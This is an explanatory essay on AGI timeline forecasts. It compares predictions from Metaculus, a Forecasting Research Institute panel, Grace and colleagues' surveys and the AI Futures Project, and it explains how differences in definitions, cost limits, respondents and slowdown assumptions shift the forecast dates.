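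The panel's median is about twenty years later than the median for Metaculus's general question, although only the Metaculus question involves a robot. Leaving out physical work should make the panel's definition easier to meet, but it is harder in other ways. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation and limits the cost, while the Metaculus criteria are four tests. The panel also answered months before GPT-6 Astra came out, while Metaculus forecasters can revise their estimates at any time.

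### Who makes the forecast

The effect of who is asked is clearer when different groups answer the same questions. The panel included superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Like the experts, they gave AGI an 80% probability, but their median year was 2047 rather than the experts' 2050.

The groups differed more when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the general public, even though the question had a fairly precise definition and no physical component.

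Past accuracy gives some reason to trust one group over another. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

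This record is some evidence that the panel's forecast of 2050 is too late, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the surprises were in mathematics, coding and AI companies' revenue. Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now were right, and the panel's definition of AGI, which covers occupations and includes a cost limit, is closer to those measures than to a mathematics benchmark. The record is also very little help in predicting when a robot will build a model car.

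### The AI Futures Project's update

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI scenarios and forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. AI reaches this milestone roughly when an AI company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even the most bullish of the group had put only a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed.

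They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They describe this as AI that is better than top human experts at "virtually all tasks", which seems to include physical work such as plumbing. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as AI that can fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

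Neither milestone requires manual skill. A Superhuman AI Researcher replaces people who write code and choose experiments on computers, and the broader definition covers only jobs that a person can do remotely. Such a system might control equipment if a remote job involved it, but it could fail to assemble the Ferrari and still meet the definition.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Lifland and colleagues are calling for a pause, so if companies take their advice, a later date won't prove the forecast wrong. If someone gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving in time without a slowdown and no chance with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%, their overall estimate is 35%.

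Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings support the prediction about AI researchers much better than the one about experts in general, because METR measured progress in AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack data from other fields, and METR's report has no evidence on how quickly it could overcome that. The objection seems right, and it applies more strongly to physical work, where data is harder to collect.

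In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that people mean different things by a "timeline". Some predict when a system with certain abilities will exist, while others predict when it will affect the physical world or when people will lose the power to change course.

The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both use definitions that leave out physical work. The AI Futures Project gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's median forecast for AGI is 2050. The definitions can't explain most of that gap, because Top-Expert-Dominating AI is in some ways the harder target. It has to match top experts instead of the 90th percentile. The two groups seem to disagree about how quickly AI will improve, and they made their forecasts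 six months apart.

### How to compare two forecasts

Before comparing dates, we should check whether two forecasts match on six points: the tasks, the threshold, the cost, the reliability, the deployment and the respondents. Here are four of the forecasts set out in that way:

| | Metaculus, general AI | Grace and colleagues, every task | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Futures Project, Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
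|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Four tests, one of them physical | All tasks, including physical ones | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical job | 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Threshold | Fixed scores and demonstrations | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th percentile | At least equal to top experts |
| Cost | No limit | Cheaper than people | Up to five times human labour | Limited by available computing power |
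| Reliability | One success is enough for the car and the Turing test | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Deployment | Not required | Not required | Commercially available | Not required |
| Respondents | About 1,900 website users, up to December 2026 | AI researchers, October 2023 | Expert panel, April and May 2026 | The project's own staff, November 2026 |
| Forecast | Median of April 2030 | Median of 2047 | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, without a major slowdown |

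When two forecasts differ in only one way, the gap between their dates is a reasonable estimate of how much that difference matters. For example, the experts and superforecasters on the panel answered the same question at the same time, so the three-year gap between their forecasts reflects who was answering. Grace and colleagues' surveys used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence in 2022 and 2023, but the median forecast moved 13 years earlier, mostly because researchers' expectations had changed.

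When forecasts differ on several points, we can sometimes still work out the direction of each effect. The panel's definition drops the robot required by the Metaculus question, which should make its date earlier. It also covers many more tasks, limits the cost and requires a product on sale, which should make the date later. From the dates alone, we can see only the combined effect of these differences. We also need to adjust for any difference in conditions before comparing forecasts, such as when one assumes no slowdown and another allows for one.

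None of these forecasts isolates the effect of physical work. A survey could do so by randomly splitting one panel in half and giving both halves the same definition, except that only one version includes physical occupations. If the median forecast were 2050 without them and 2060 with them, a fair estimate would be that the panel expects physical work to take ten years longer.
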